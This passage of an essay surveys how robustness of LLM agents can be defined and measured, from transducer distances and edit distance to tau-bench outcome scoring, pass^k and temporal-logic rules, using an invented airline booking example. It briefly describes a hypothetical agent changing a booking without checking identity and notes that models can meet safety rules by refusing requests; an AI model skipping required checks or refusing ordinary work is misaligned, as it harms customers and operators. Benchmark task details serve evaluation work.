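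$$d_{\text{out}}(f(s), f(t)) \le K\, d_{\text{in}}(s,t)$$

for all inputs $s$ and $t$ that are a finite distance apart. The distances can be as simple as the number of positions at which two strings differ.

Their introductory example compares two machines on a pair of inputs that differ only in the first letter. One machine returns a row of a's for the first input and an equally long row of b's for the second. The difference between these outputs grows with the length of the inputs, which has no limit, so no $K$ is large enough for this machine. The other machine's outputs also differ only in the first letter, and it is 1-robust.

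The definition is weaker when runs have a maximum length. Any change to a text affects at least one character, so the input distance is at least 1. If the airline cuts off every run after 30 steps, no two runs are more than 30 edits apart, and every agent satisfies the definition with $K = 30$. The developer has to choose a much smaller $K$, and the theory does not determine which value to use.

Checking whether a transducer is $K$-robust for a given $K$ is undecidable, even for deterministic transducers. The proof uses the Post correspondence problem, in which the task is to find a sequence of word pairs from a given list whose left-hand words, joined together, spell the same string as the right-hand words. For example, the pairs (a, ab) and (ba, a), taken in order, give "aba" on each side. No algorithm can decide for every list whether a solution exists. Henzinger and colleagues build a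 transducer that reads a sequence of pair numbers and writes out either the left-hand or the right-hand words. They choose the distances so that the output distance exceeds the input distance only if the two sides spell the same string. An algorithm that checked 1-robustness would therefore solve the Post problem, and rescaling the output distance extends the result to every other $K$.

Henzinger and colleagues can check a given $K$ in polynomial time if the machine's output can't get arbitrarily far ahead of its input or behind it, and if sufficiently simple automata can compute the distances. All machines that write one letter for each letter they read meet the first condition. *Edit Distance of Finite State Transducers* (Aiswarya, Manuel and Sunny, 2024) shows how to compute the greatest distance between the outputs of two transducers on the same input, which would suit a developer comparing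 two versions of a system.

These results don't help much with language models. A model with a limited context is a finite-state machine in principle, but it has far too many possible contexts for an algorithm to go through. The model can also return several outputs for one input, so the definition needs a distance between sets of outputs. Henzinger and colleagues consider three such distances, and checking $K$ is decidable for only one of them, the distance between the two outputs that are furthest apart. But identical inputs normally have distance 0, so with this distance the definition requires all their possible outputs to be the same, and a system whose output varies at all fails for every $K$.

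### Effects that must fade

If the distance measures how far off course a system is at a given moment, a proportional limit allows it to stay slightly off course for ever. Control engineers also want it to recover. Tabuada, Balkan and colleagues (2012), in *Input-output robustness for discrete systems*, worked on this idea for systems that move in separate steps. Rungger and Tabuada (2013), in *A Notion of Robustness for Cyber-Physical Systems*, extend it to machines that combine software with physical parts. They assign a cost $I_t$ to the disturbance at step $t$ and a cost $O_t$ to the system's departure from its intended behaviour, and require

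$$O_t \le \max_{t' \le t}\ \mu\big(\gamma(I_{t'}),\, t-t'\big).$$

Here $\gamma$ converts the size of a disturbance into the largest effect it may have, and $\mu$ shrinks that allowance as steps pass. If $\gamma$ doubles the disturbance and $\mu$ halves the allowance at each step, a disturbance of size 1 permits a departure of 2 at once, 1 a step later and 0.5 after that. *Input-Output Robustness of Software Systems*, a poster on the same theory, reports that an algorithm can check the requirement in polynomial time when all the parts are finite-state.

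The requirement can distinguish run D from run E in the airline example. Let the departure score be 1 while the booking is on the wrong date and 0 otherwise. In run D the score becomes 1 at step 5 and returns to 0 at step 6, but in run E it never returns to 0.

Rungger and Tabuada designed the definition for systems that run indefinitely, but a booking call ends after six or seven steps. An error at the last step has no time to fade. The effect of a reworded message can also appear late, because the message stays in the history. In the example above, the allowance five steps after a disturbance of size 1 is only about 0.06, so even run D would fail.

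### Distance from a reference model

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, apply a similar idea to language models. They study *context drift*, the gradual departure of a model's replies from the user's original goal, and conclude that it levels off instead of growing with the conversation. At each turn, a test model and a reference model receive the same history. Let $q_t(y)$ and $p_t(y)$ be the probabilities that the test model and the reference model give to a reply $y$. The distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

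$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}.$$

The divergence is 0 when the two models assign the same probability to every reply, and it grows when the test model assigns high probability to replies that are unlikely under the reference model. The reference model is GPT-4.1, which also receives the user's original goal.

In one experiment, models rewrote a passage over eight turns as three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while new instructions pushed for a chattier style. The other experiment used τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations in retail and air travel. The test models played the customer, so the results don't measure an agent that calls tools. In some runs, a reminder restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. A separate language model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted the customer's profile, goal and context. The table gives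 averages over all turns on τ-bench.

| Test model | Divergence | Divergence with reminders | Score | Score with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B Instruct | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

Without reminders, the divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band from early to late turns. Dongre and colleagues describe this with the recurrence

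$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t,$$

where $g_t$ is a systematic push, $\eta_t$ is limited random noise and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a reminder. If $g_t$ pulls high values down and low values up, the divergence settles near a level $D^*$. The levelling-off follows from that assumption, so the recurrence describes the pattern without explaining it. Dongre and colleagues themselves present it as an aid to interpretation and not as a universal proof.

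They test for the pull by fitting a straight line to the change in divergence, $D_{t+1}-D_t$, against the current divergence, $D_t$. The slopes are all negative, which they interpret as a restoring force. But independent random values around a fixed average would also give a negative slope, about −1, because an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one. Four of the six slopes lie between −0.95 and −1.25. If the values were independent, the divergence still wouldn't grow, but there would be no evidence that anything corrects it. For LLaMA-3.1-8B with reminders, the slope is −2.44. Under the fitted line, each departure from $D^*$ would then be 1.44 times as large as the previous one and in the opposite direction, so the divergence would move further and further from its supposed equilibrium.

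The evidence on reminders is also mixed. They reduced the average divergence on τ-bench by 6 to 12%, but the fitted level for LLaMA-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7. Another table in the paper lists divergences between 0.21 and 0.53, which don't match the scale of either experiment.

### What a stable distance implies about correctness

A stable distance from the reference doesn't mean the replies are good. On τ-bench the divergence stayed level while the scores averaged between 2.7 and 2.9 out of 5. Dongre and colleagues accept that $D_t$ is only a proxy for drift and that GPT-4.1 is not ground truth. A test model that corrected one of GPT-4.1's mistakes would diverge from it more than a model that repeated the mistake.

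Two runs can also keep moving apart while $D_t$ stays level. Both models receive the same history at every turn, so $D_t$ measures only their disagreement about the next reply. When the histories come from the test model's own conversations, the divergence between whole conversations is the sum of the expected divergences at each turn. At 5.8 per turn, it reaches 58 after ten turns.

A small enough distance from a correct reference limits how often the test model can make errors. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance of any event differs between the two models by at most $\sqrt{D_t/2}$ (with natural logarithms). If the reference makes an error in 2% of its replies and $D_t$ is 0.02, the test model makes that error in at most 12%. At the $D_t$ values measured on τ-bench, the limit is above 1, so it gives no guarantee.

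### Edit distance between action sequences

Testers of agents usually compare the actions themselves. The *Levenshtein distance* between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence gives a *normalised edit distance* between 0 and 1:

$$d(F,F') = \frac{\mathrm{ED}(\sigma_F,\sigma_{F'})}{\max(T_F,T_{F'})},$$

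where $\sigma_F$ lists the names of the actions in run $F$, and $T_F$ is its number of steps. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, and Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, both use one minus this distance as a measure of consistency. Yagubyan counts only tool calls. Bouchard and Chauhan include messages and also compare the sets of actions that two runs contain, ignoring order and repetition.

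The table shows these measures for the airline runs. The last column is the share of action names from the two runs that appear in only one of them.

| Run | Edits needed | Edit distance, all steps | Edit distance, tool calls only | Distance between action sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2/6 | 2/3 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| D | 1 | 1/7 | 1/4 | 0 |
| E | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

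Run B has the largest edit distance from the reference, although the airline's rules allow everything in it. Run C, which skips the identity check, is half as far from the reference. Run E leaves the customer with a ticket for the wrong day, but its distance is 0 because it has the same kinds of action as the reference, in the same order. A developer who set a limit of 0.2 would reject B and accept the other four.

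### Repairing the measure

If the edit distance also allows a swap of neighbouring actions, B needs one edit and ties with C. If we compare the sets of actions instead, only C differs. Comparing sets may also give more repeatable results, since *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that agents repeat their choice of actions more consistently than their order. But because sets ignore order, a run that checked the customer's identity after changing the booking would also have a distance of 0.

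To detect run E, we have to compare arguments, the values that the agent passes to a tool. Yagubyan pairs the tool calls of two runs by position, divides the number of matching arguments in each pair by the number of distinct ones, and averages the results. Suppose the change call has two arguments, a booking code and a date, and the other calls match. Run E scores (1 + 1 + 1/3)/3, or about 0.78, where 1 means full agreement. Run B scores 0.33 because its first two calls are in the opposite order, and run C scores 0 because the missing check shifts every later call. The wrong date now lowers run E's score, but no other run that differs from the reference scores higher. Run D also scores 0.78 because the comparison ignores the extra call that corrects the date.

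Yagubyan's experiment shows another drawback of comparing arguments. Six models each attempted 19 short tasks ten times with identical inputs, for a total of 1,140 runs. On average, the similarity of the tool sequences was 0.87 and the agreement of their arguments was 0.69. The success rate was 90.2% for the half of the model-task combinations with more similar sequences and 61.2% for the other half. Agreement of arguments did not predict success, apparently because most differences were harmless, such as "Alice" for "alice". So many harmless differences make a harmful one, such as a wrong date, hard to notice.

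The link between similar sequences and success is less informative than it looks, because Yagubyan marked any run that left out a required tool as a failure, and leaving out a tool also makes a sequence less similar to the others. An agent can also fail in the same way every time, so *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) treats consistency as independent of correctness.

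Another fix is to weight the actions. A developer could assign a weight of 0.1 to moving, adding or removing a flight search, 1 to a missing identity check and 5 to a change call with the wrong date. Run B would then have a divergence of 0.1, C would have 1, and D and E would have 5 each. This order is sensible apart from the tie between D and E. But someone has to decide which mistakes matter, and how much, for each set of tools, which is much of the work that the definition was supposed to avoid.

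Comparing states is a more thorough change. *GraphACM* (2026) combines repeated runs into a graph in which equivalent states share a node and each action links one node to the next, so the graph shows where runs meet and diverge. In the airline example, run B and the reference run start differently, but both reach a state in which the agent has verified the customer and knows the flights, and they take the same actions from there. Runs D and E share a node after the wrong change call. The graph shows that one then corrects the date and the other confirms it, but not which of them is right. The method needs a rule for when two states are equivalent, and enough runs to visit the same states repeatedly. In a long conversation with free text, a strict rule would find few matches, and a loose one could merge a correct state with a wrong one.

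Bouchard and Chauhan also give two complete transcripts to a separate language model, which judges whether both runs reach the same outcome. The method needs extra runs, and for each task they made one at the model's most predictable setting and three with random variation. In tests of five models on four sets of tasks, this measure and the comparison of action sets usually predicted success better than the other consistency measures, though the margins of error were too wide for a firm ranking. A judge that looks only at outcomes would accept run B and would reject run E if it noticed the date. It would also accept run C, because skipping the identity check did not change the booking.

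### When the path itself matters

In some settings, the developer wants every run to follow the same path for its own sake. Yagubyan gives the examples of tests that pass on one run and fail on the next, failures engineers can't reproduce, and agents that send a duplicate email when rerun. Auditing is perhaps the clearest case, because an auditor who examines 50 of the airline's 10,000 booking changes can infer more about the rest if the agent follows one procedure. The airline may also want two customers with the same request to go through the same checks, however they phrase it.

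Under this definition, some steps can differ between runs. The auditor needs the identity check, the customer's consent and the charge to appear in the record in a recognisable form, but has little reason to care when the agent searched for flights. If the steps must always come in a fixed order, ordinary program code can enforce that order more reliably than a similarity test can, while the language model writes the messages.

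### Runs that diverge without a perturbation

According to Part 2 of the ISO/IEC series, stability properties suit domains where the expected behaviour has some regularity, and developers should not use them on chaotic systems, where tiny differences in the starting conditions grow until the results have little in common. According to the 2022 draft of Part 2, this is because the property "will not be relevant" there, though it can still help to compare networks.

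Language models show some of this behaviour. *Chaos in reason* (2026) followed pairs of runs after a tiny perturbation. At first both runs chose the same tokens (the units of text a model produces one at a time), and the difference was detectable only inside the network, where it could shrink. Once a single token differed, the runs separated quickly. Because tokens are discrete, the study could not reliably estimate an overall rate of separation, the usual measure of chaos, so it shows strong sensitivity but not chaos in the strict sense. Runs may also diverge without a deliberate change. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) points out that rounding in computer arithmetic varies between types of hardware, which could be enough to alter a model's output.

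The caution applies to language-model agents even if they are not strictly chaotic, because their runs differ when the inputs are identical. Yagubyan's average similarity of 0.87 between such runs corresponds to a distance of 0.13. For Llama 3.3 70B the distance was 0.29, more than the 1/4 between run D and the reference run on the same measure. For an agent like that, a tester who saw only run D could not attribute the difference to the rewording.

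The tester can instead repeat the reference run several times, measure how far apart those runs are, and subtract that from the average distance between perturbed runs and reference runs. If identical inputs give 0.29 and reworded ones give 0.33, only 0.04 can be attributed to the rewording. This fits the use that the ISO/IEC draft still allows, because a developer can compare two agents by how much a perturbation adds to their ordinary variation. The method requires extra runs for every task, and it would still miss run E, whose edit distance from a run with the reference sequence is 0 however many runs the tester adds.

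## Defining robustness by the final outcome

A tester can also check only how a run ended. Under this definition, an agent is robust if perturbations don't make it much less likely to finish with the right result.

The main argument for the definition is that users care about results. A customer who holds a seat on 13 June and has paid $50 has what she asked for, whether the agent searched for flights before or after it checked her identity. Mohammadi and colleagues class task completion as a black-box measure, one that evaluates an agent's performance from the user's point of view. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, says its τ-bench tests measure whether a model can "reliably help someone complete a task from beginning to end".

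Different paths can also lead to the same result. Run B broke no rule, but it was the furthest from the reference run by edit distance. A check of the final bookings finds no difference between the two runs.

The check is also easy to automate, because a program can compare two database records exactly but can't reliably tell whether two free-text replies mean the same thing. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) note in *τ-bench* that judging agents often requires end users to say whether the agent resolved the problem and experts to say whether it followed the rules. They replaced those judgements with a comparison of databases.

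### A limit on the fall in success

Suppose a tester gives the agent $m$ tasks. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the agent succeeds at task $i$ under ordinary conditions, and $p'_i$ the probability after a perturbation of a stated kind, such as a rewording. The agent is robust with tolerance $\varepsilon$ if

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(p_i-p'_i)\ \le\ \varepsilon.$$

Mohammadi and colleagues describe a common robustness test that similarly measures the drop in success rate after systematic changes to standard prompts. With a tolerance of 0.05, an agent that completes 90% of booking changes has to complete at least 85% when customers reword their requests.

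A stricter rule would require each task's verdict to stay the same after the perturbation. This is the single-response formula with pass or fail in place of the classifier's label. An agent can break this rule without its average falling. Suppose it passes 80 of 100 tasks both before and after a rewording, but ten tasks that used to pass now fail and ten that used to fail now pass. The airline serves as many customers as before, but a developer would want to know that the rewording broke ten kinds of request.

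Requiring every verdict to stay the same is too strict for a system whose output varies. If an agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time, two runs with identical inputs disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so the verdict will often change without any perturbation. A workable version limits the drop in each task's success probability, $p_i - p'_i \le \varepsilon$ for every $i$. This would catch the ten broken requests, but it requires enough runs of each task to estimate its success rate. With five runs per task, the estimate can only change in steps of 20 percentage points.

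An agent that rarely succeeds can easily meet either limit, since an agent that completes 4% of its tasks can't lose more than four percentage points. A fall in success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the starting rate.

### How τ-bench scores a run

Yao and colleagues built a simulated online shop with 115 tasks and a simulated airline with 50. Each has a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy that the agent must follow. GPT-4 plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see. The tools are ordinary code, so the same call on the same database always has the same effect.

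In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The correct result is a single database change that returns the bottle and refunds a particular credit card. The agent's messages must also contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

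The score for a run is

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}.$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the target, and the second is 1 if the messages contain all the required information. Each factor is otherwise 0, so a run either passes or fails. The comparison covers the whole database, so it also catches side effects, such as cancelling another order after returning the bottle. Calls that only read the database don't affect the score. The check on messages is cruder because it searches for strings, so an agent could give the right figure early, contradict it later and still pass.

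An exact comparison only works if a task has one correct final state, so writing the tasks takes much of the effort. If an instruction left out the customer's preferred payment method, the simulated customer might choose different cards in different runs, and correct runs would end with different databases. Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction, ran an agent on it, read the record and removed any ambiguity they found. They then ran every retail task more than 40 times and examined the tasks with low success rates.

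Once the tasks exist, testing is cheap. The best agent in 2024 cost $0.38 per retail task and the simulated customer cost $0.23, so one run of all 115 tasks cost about $70. Yao and colleagues put the cost at around $200, which would be consistent with three runs per task.

But the score doesn't show why a run failed. Yao and colleagues had to read 40 failed runs by hand to find the causes. Four of the failures came from mistakes in the customer's instruction. In 55% of the other 36, the agent passed a wrong argument to a tool or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In 25% it chose the wrong kind of action, and in 19% it completed only part of the request. A per-step test would have located many of these errors automatically.

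*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) extended the method to tasks where the customer also has tools. In its telecom tasks, the agent has to guide the customer through some of the actions, so the final state depends on both of them. The benchmark still includes the retail and airline tasks. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a run of a retail or airline task passes if the final database is right and the agent has told the customer everything essential.

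### Success in every run

An agent with an 80% success rate may always succeed on four kinds of request in five and always fail on the fifth, or it may fail one time in five on every kind. To distinguish these cases, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that $k$ independent runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can generate several solutions and keep one that passes the tests, but not tasks like changing an airline booking, where the agent can't make several attempts and keep the best result.

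If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$, the probability of $k$ successes in a row is $p^k$. The tester doesn't know $p$, but has $n$ runs of the task, of which $c$ succeeded. Any group of $k$ different runs has a probability of $p^k$ of containing only successes. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ such groups among the $n$ runs, and $\binom{c}{k}$ of them contain only successes. On average, then, the fraction

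$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

equals $p^k$, which makes it an unbiased estimate. Averaging it over all the tasks gives pass^k.

Suppose the airline agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs and $k = 4$. There are 70 ways to choose four runs from eight and 15 ways to choose four from the six successes, so the estimate is 15/70, or about 0.21. A simpler method, raising the observed success rate of 0.75 to the fourth power, gives about 0.32.

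The two figures differ because the simpler method amounts to choosing four runs with replacement, so it can count the same success more than once. The chance that the first chosen run succeeded is 6/8. Without replacement, the next chances are 5/7, 4/6 and 3/5, because each success chosen leaves one fewer success and one fewer run. The product of all four is 0.21.

The simpler method also gives figures that are too high on average. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 0.75, so its true chance of four successes in a row is 0.32. For a batch of eight runs, the fraction is 0.21 with six successes, 0.5 with seven and 1 with eight, and it averages 0.32 over many batches. Raising each batch's success rate to the fourth power gives an average of 0.39. The difference shrinks as the number of runs per batch grows.

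It also matters whether success rates are averaged across tasks before or after calculating the chance that all eight runs succeed. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in 61.2% of retail runs. If it had been equally good at every task, it would have succeeded in all eight runs of a task only about 2% of the time (0.612 to the eighth power), but Yao and colleagues report a pass^8 of just under 25%. The agent must have been reliable at some tasks and poor at others.

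Pass^k measures consistency more directly than robustness, because the task, the database and the customer's instruction stay the same across runs. But the simulated customer phrases the request differently each time, so pass^k also partly tests robustness to rewording. A tester could do this deliberately by using a different wording in each of the $k$ runs. Pass^k would then be the probability that the agent handles all $k$ wordings, which is close to what an airline wants to know.

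### Scores since 2024

GPT-4o had the highest scores in the original tests, 61.2% on retail tasks and 35.2% on airline tasks. Claude 3 Opus scored 44.2% and 34.7%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo 20.0% and 10.8%. Sierra reports that Anthropic later cited τ-bench results when it released new Claude models and began to discuss pass^k in the accompanying documents.

Agents now do much better on the airline tasks. On Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a public results page, the agent with the most consistent behaviour succeeded in 83.1% of runs. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 35.2% from 2024, because the page leaves out 24 of the 50 original tasks for known faults in their grading or wording.

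The newer tasks are harder. τ-Knowledge requires the agent to find the relevant rules in a large collection of internal company documents. The best pass^1, the ordinary success rate, rose from 25.5% in March 2026 to 37.4% in May, according to the news section of Barres's website.

*τ-Voice* (2026) moves the customer-service tasks from text to live speech. GPT-5 with reasoning completed 85% of 278 tasks in text, while voice agents completed between 31% and 51% with clean audio. Part of this gap of at least 34 percentage points may have nothing to do with speech, because the voice agents run on different models.

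### The Princeton reliability study

The most thorough test of robustness by outcomes so far is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Princeton researchers, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). They used the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. GAIA's answers are short, so a program can check them against a key.

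The researchers ran each task five times under ordinary conditions, with the models' random variation switched off where the provider allowed it. They then applied three kinds of perturbation:

- *Rewordings.* GPT-4o wrote five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- *Faults.* A program interfered with tool calls with a probability of 0.2. Timeouts made up 30% of the faults and server errors 25%, and the rest included rate limits, lost connections and damaged replies.
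- *Changes of format.* Tools returned the same information in a different form. For example, "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM" and the field "flight_number" became "flightNumber".

The score for each kind is the success rate under perturbation divided by the ordinary success rate, with a maximum of 1:

$$R=\min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{perturbed}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{ordinary}}},\ 1\right).$$

An agent that succeeds in 80% of ordinary runs and 72% of reworded ones scores 0.9 (72/80) for rewordings. The overall robustness score is the average of the three ratios.

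The researchers measured consistency separately. For each task, they computed $(2\hat p-1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate over the five runs. The score is 1 if all five runs have the same verdict, 0.36 if they split four to one and 0.04 if they split three to two. An agent that fails every run therefore scores 1. The most consistent agent on Princeton HAL's page averages 0.77, the score it would get if 64% of its tasks had five matching verdicts and the rest split four to one.

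### What the study found

Most models scored close to 1 for faults and changes of format, especially on the airline tasks, so these tests hardly separated them. Rewordings separated them much better. When tasks were reworded, most of the leading models lost little on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The Princeton researchers attribute this to the freedom that GAIA allows. A reworded booking request still leads to one of a few valid tool calls, but a slightly different reading of a research question can start an entirely different web search. GAIA also requires exact answers, which may contribute if a rewording makes the required format less clear.

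The paper calls it surprising that models cope with technical failures but struggle with changes in phrasing. Retries built into the fault test may be a simpler explanation. According to the paper's code outline, when a fault occurs, the program that caused it also retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.1, so only about 2% of all calls return a fault to the agent. An agent that makes ten tool calls has an 81% chance of never seeing a fault. If the real code matches the outline, the high scores for faults mostly reflect the retries and provide little evidence that the models can recover on their own.

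The researchers describe a filter that removes very short rewordings, but no check that the rest keep the original meaning. One of their examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording asks for the population of Paris, which completes the first part of the task for the agent. Other rewordings may have made tasks harder, so the scores probably reflect changes in difficulty as well as sensitivity to phrasing.

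The overall reliability score is the average of robustness, consistency and predictability, where predictability measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months of model releases, this score improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. Agents became better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they became no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can solve a task in more ways.

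Even the most consistent agent on Princeton HAL's page repeats the order of its actions less reliably (0.79) than its choice of actions (0.88). That difference doesn't matter for a test of outcomes unless the order affects the result.

The slow progress needs some care in interpretation, because the score gives equal weight to quantities that a developer might value very differently. On GAIA, it also includes variation in cost and in the order of actions, which need not harm the user. On the airline tasks, the score is also fairly closely linked to accuracy. Among the five most consistent agents on Princeton HAL's page, accuracy ranges from 32.1% to 83.1%, and overall reliability rises with it from 0.69 to 0.88. But an agent with 32.1% accuracy has the same consistency score, 0.76, as one with 80.8%, so consistency alone is a poor guide to how good an agent is.

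### Ratios and differences

The Princeton researchers divide the two success rates because they want a measure of robustness that doesn't depend on how capable the agent is. Subtracting the rates would make an agent that falls from 20% to 10% look more robust than one that falls from 90% to 75%, even though the first agent lost half of its successes.

Dividing causes a different problem because it can give the same score to losses of very different sizes. The table compares the measures for two invented agents and for the two averages that Xu and colleagues reported in *AgentPerturb*.

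| Case | Success before | Success after | Ratio | Fall in points | Increase in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 90% | 81% | 0.90 | 9 | 1.9 times |
| Weak agent | 40% | 36% | 0.90 | 4 | 1.07 times |
| APEX-Agents average | 70.3% | 55.0% | 0.78 | 15.3 | 1.5 times |
| Toolathlon average | 25.0% | 18.4% | 0.74 | 6.6 | 1.09 times |

The strong and the weak agent get the same ratio, although the perturbation causes nine more failures in every 100 tasks for the strong agent and four more for the weak one. The strong agent's failures nearly double, from 10 to 19, while the weak agent's rise only from 60 to 64. An airline that employs staff to correct the agent's mistakes would notice the first increase much more. In *AgentPerturb*, the average ratio shows more damage from the perturbations on Toolathlon, while the average difference shows more on APEX-Agents.

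Capping the ratio at 1 biases the score downward. If rewording has no effect on an agent, chance will still put its success rate in the reworded runs slightly above its ordinary rate about as often as below it. The cap turns every gain into a 1 but keeps every loss, so the average score falls below 1. With 130 ordinary and 130 reworded runs, as in the airline test, an agent that succeeds in each run with probability 0.8 would score about 0.975 on average. This bias is small, but it matters when most scores are close to 1.

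The cap also hides gains. If success rises from 40% to 48% after a change of format, the agent scores 1, the same as if success had stayed at 40%. The developer would want to know that the new format is better, or that the original test was harder than intended.

Averaging the three ratios can hide a weakness too. An agent with 0.98 for faults, 0.98 for formats and 0.75 for rewordings has an overall robustness of 0.90, although it loses a quarter of its successes when customers phrase things differently. Reporting the two success rates for each kind of perturbation is more informative, and readers can calculate a ratio or a difference from them.

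### The five booking runs

In the airline example, the target is a seat on 13 June and a single $50 fee. Runs A, B, C and D end in that state and pass. Run E ends with a seat on 14 June and fails, even though its sequence of actions matches the reference run exactly.

Whether D passes depends on what the airline's database contains. If it keeps a log of every change, the final records show two changes where the target has one, and an exact comparison would reject the run unless the tester leaves out the log. The task's rules also matter. The τ-bench shop allows only one modification to a pending order, so an agent that entered the wrong item there couldn't correct it, and a run like D would end like E.

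Run C also passes, although the agent never checked the customer's identity. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their score can miss rule violations, such as a return the customer never confirmed. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) would count C as a failure, because they argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that failure must include unacceptable processes as well as wrong results.

This choice greatly affects the measured robustness. Suppose the reworded request leads to each of the five runs equally often. Judged by the final outcome, the agent succeeds 80% of the time and has a 0.41 probability of succeeding four times in a row. If C counts as a failure, these figures drop to 60% and 0.13.

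## Defining robustness by rules on the whole run

Run C passes a check of the final bookings because a skipped identity check leaves no trace in them. To fail it, a tester has to look at what happened on the way. One method is to write rules for the whole run, such as "check the customer's identity before changing a booking". The runs that keep every rule form the set $P$ of acceptable runs, and an agent is robust if its runs stay in $P$ under every allowed perturbation. Because a language model's output varies, the requirement has to be a probability:

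$$\text{for every } \delta \in \Delta:\quad \Pr(\tau_\delta \in P)\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of allowed perturbations, $\tau_\delta$ is a run under perturbation $\delta$, and $\varepsilon$ is the violation rate that the developer will accept.

This property, *trajectory acceptability*, needs no reference run. Two runs can differ in every message and both be acceptable. If the agent skipped the identity check every time, its perturbed runs would match the reference run, and only a rule would reveal the fault. ISO/IEC's reachability is the closest property in the standards, but it concerns the states an agent can reach, not the order of events on the way.

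### Safety and liveness

A *safety* rule requires that something bad never happens, for example that the agent never changes a booking before verifying the customer. A *liveness* rule requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the customer gets a seat on 13 June.

Safety and liveness rules differ in when a tester can be sure of a violation. Once the agent in run C changes the booking at step 4, nothing it does later can undo the breach. But an agent may still correct a wrong date at step 5, as in run D, so a tester can fail run E on the liveness rule only at the end. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, therefore use four verdicts while a run is in progress: kept for good, broken for good, kept so far and broken so far. A step limit makes this difference less clear, because "eventually" then means "within 30 steps",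 which a tester can check at step 30.

An agent needs both kinds of rule, because it could keep every safety rule by refusing every request. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) requires every file path, name and number in an answer to appear in an earlier tool reply. When Elkoussy and Perez told models to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, more answers kept this rule, but for the larger models most of the gain came from refusals, which contain nothing to check.

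### Three rules for the booking change

According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), most work on verifying language-model agents writes its rules in *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The classical version describes runs that never end. The version for finite runs, LTL$_f$, suits a conversation because it has a last step. It uses four operators:

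- $\mathsf{X}\,p$: $p$ holds at the next step.
- $\mathsf{F}\,p$: $p$ holds now or at some later step.
- $\mathsf{G}\,p$: $p$ holds now and at every later step.
- $p\ \mathsf{U}\ q$: $q$ holds now or at some later step, and $p$ holds at every step until then.

The rule that the identity check comes before any change is

$$(\neg\text{change}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{verified})\ \lor\ \mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{change}.$$

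"Change" is true at a step where the agent calls the booking-change tool. "Verified" is true at a step where the identity tool confirms the customer, so a call that returns "no match" doesn't count. Run B satisfies the rule because the confirmation comes at step 2 and there is no change at step 1. Run C has a change but no confirmation, so both halves of the formula are false. The second half covers conversations with no change, for example because the customer only had a question.

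For the fee, let $n$ be the number of times the customer has paid it by the end of a step:

$$\mathsf{G}\,(n \le 1)\ \land\ \mathsf{G}\,(\text{change} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,(n = 1)).$$

The first part is a safety rule that protects the customer from paying twice. The second is a liveness rule that requires a payment once the booking changes, which protects the airline. Run D satisfies both, since the agent changes the booking twice but charges the customer only once.

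The rule that the agent eventually meets the request is

$$\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,(\text{seat on 13 June}).$$

A rule with $\mathsf{F}$ alone would pass a run in which the agent moved the customer to 13 June and then away again. Adding $\mathsf{G}$ requires the seat to stay on 13 June from some step until the end. In a finite run, this is the same as requiring the seat to be on 13 June at the last step, so a check of the final booking is one of many rules that can be written this way.

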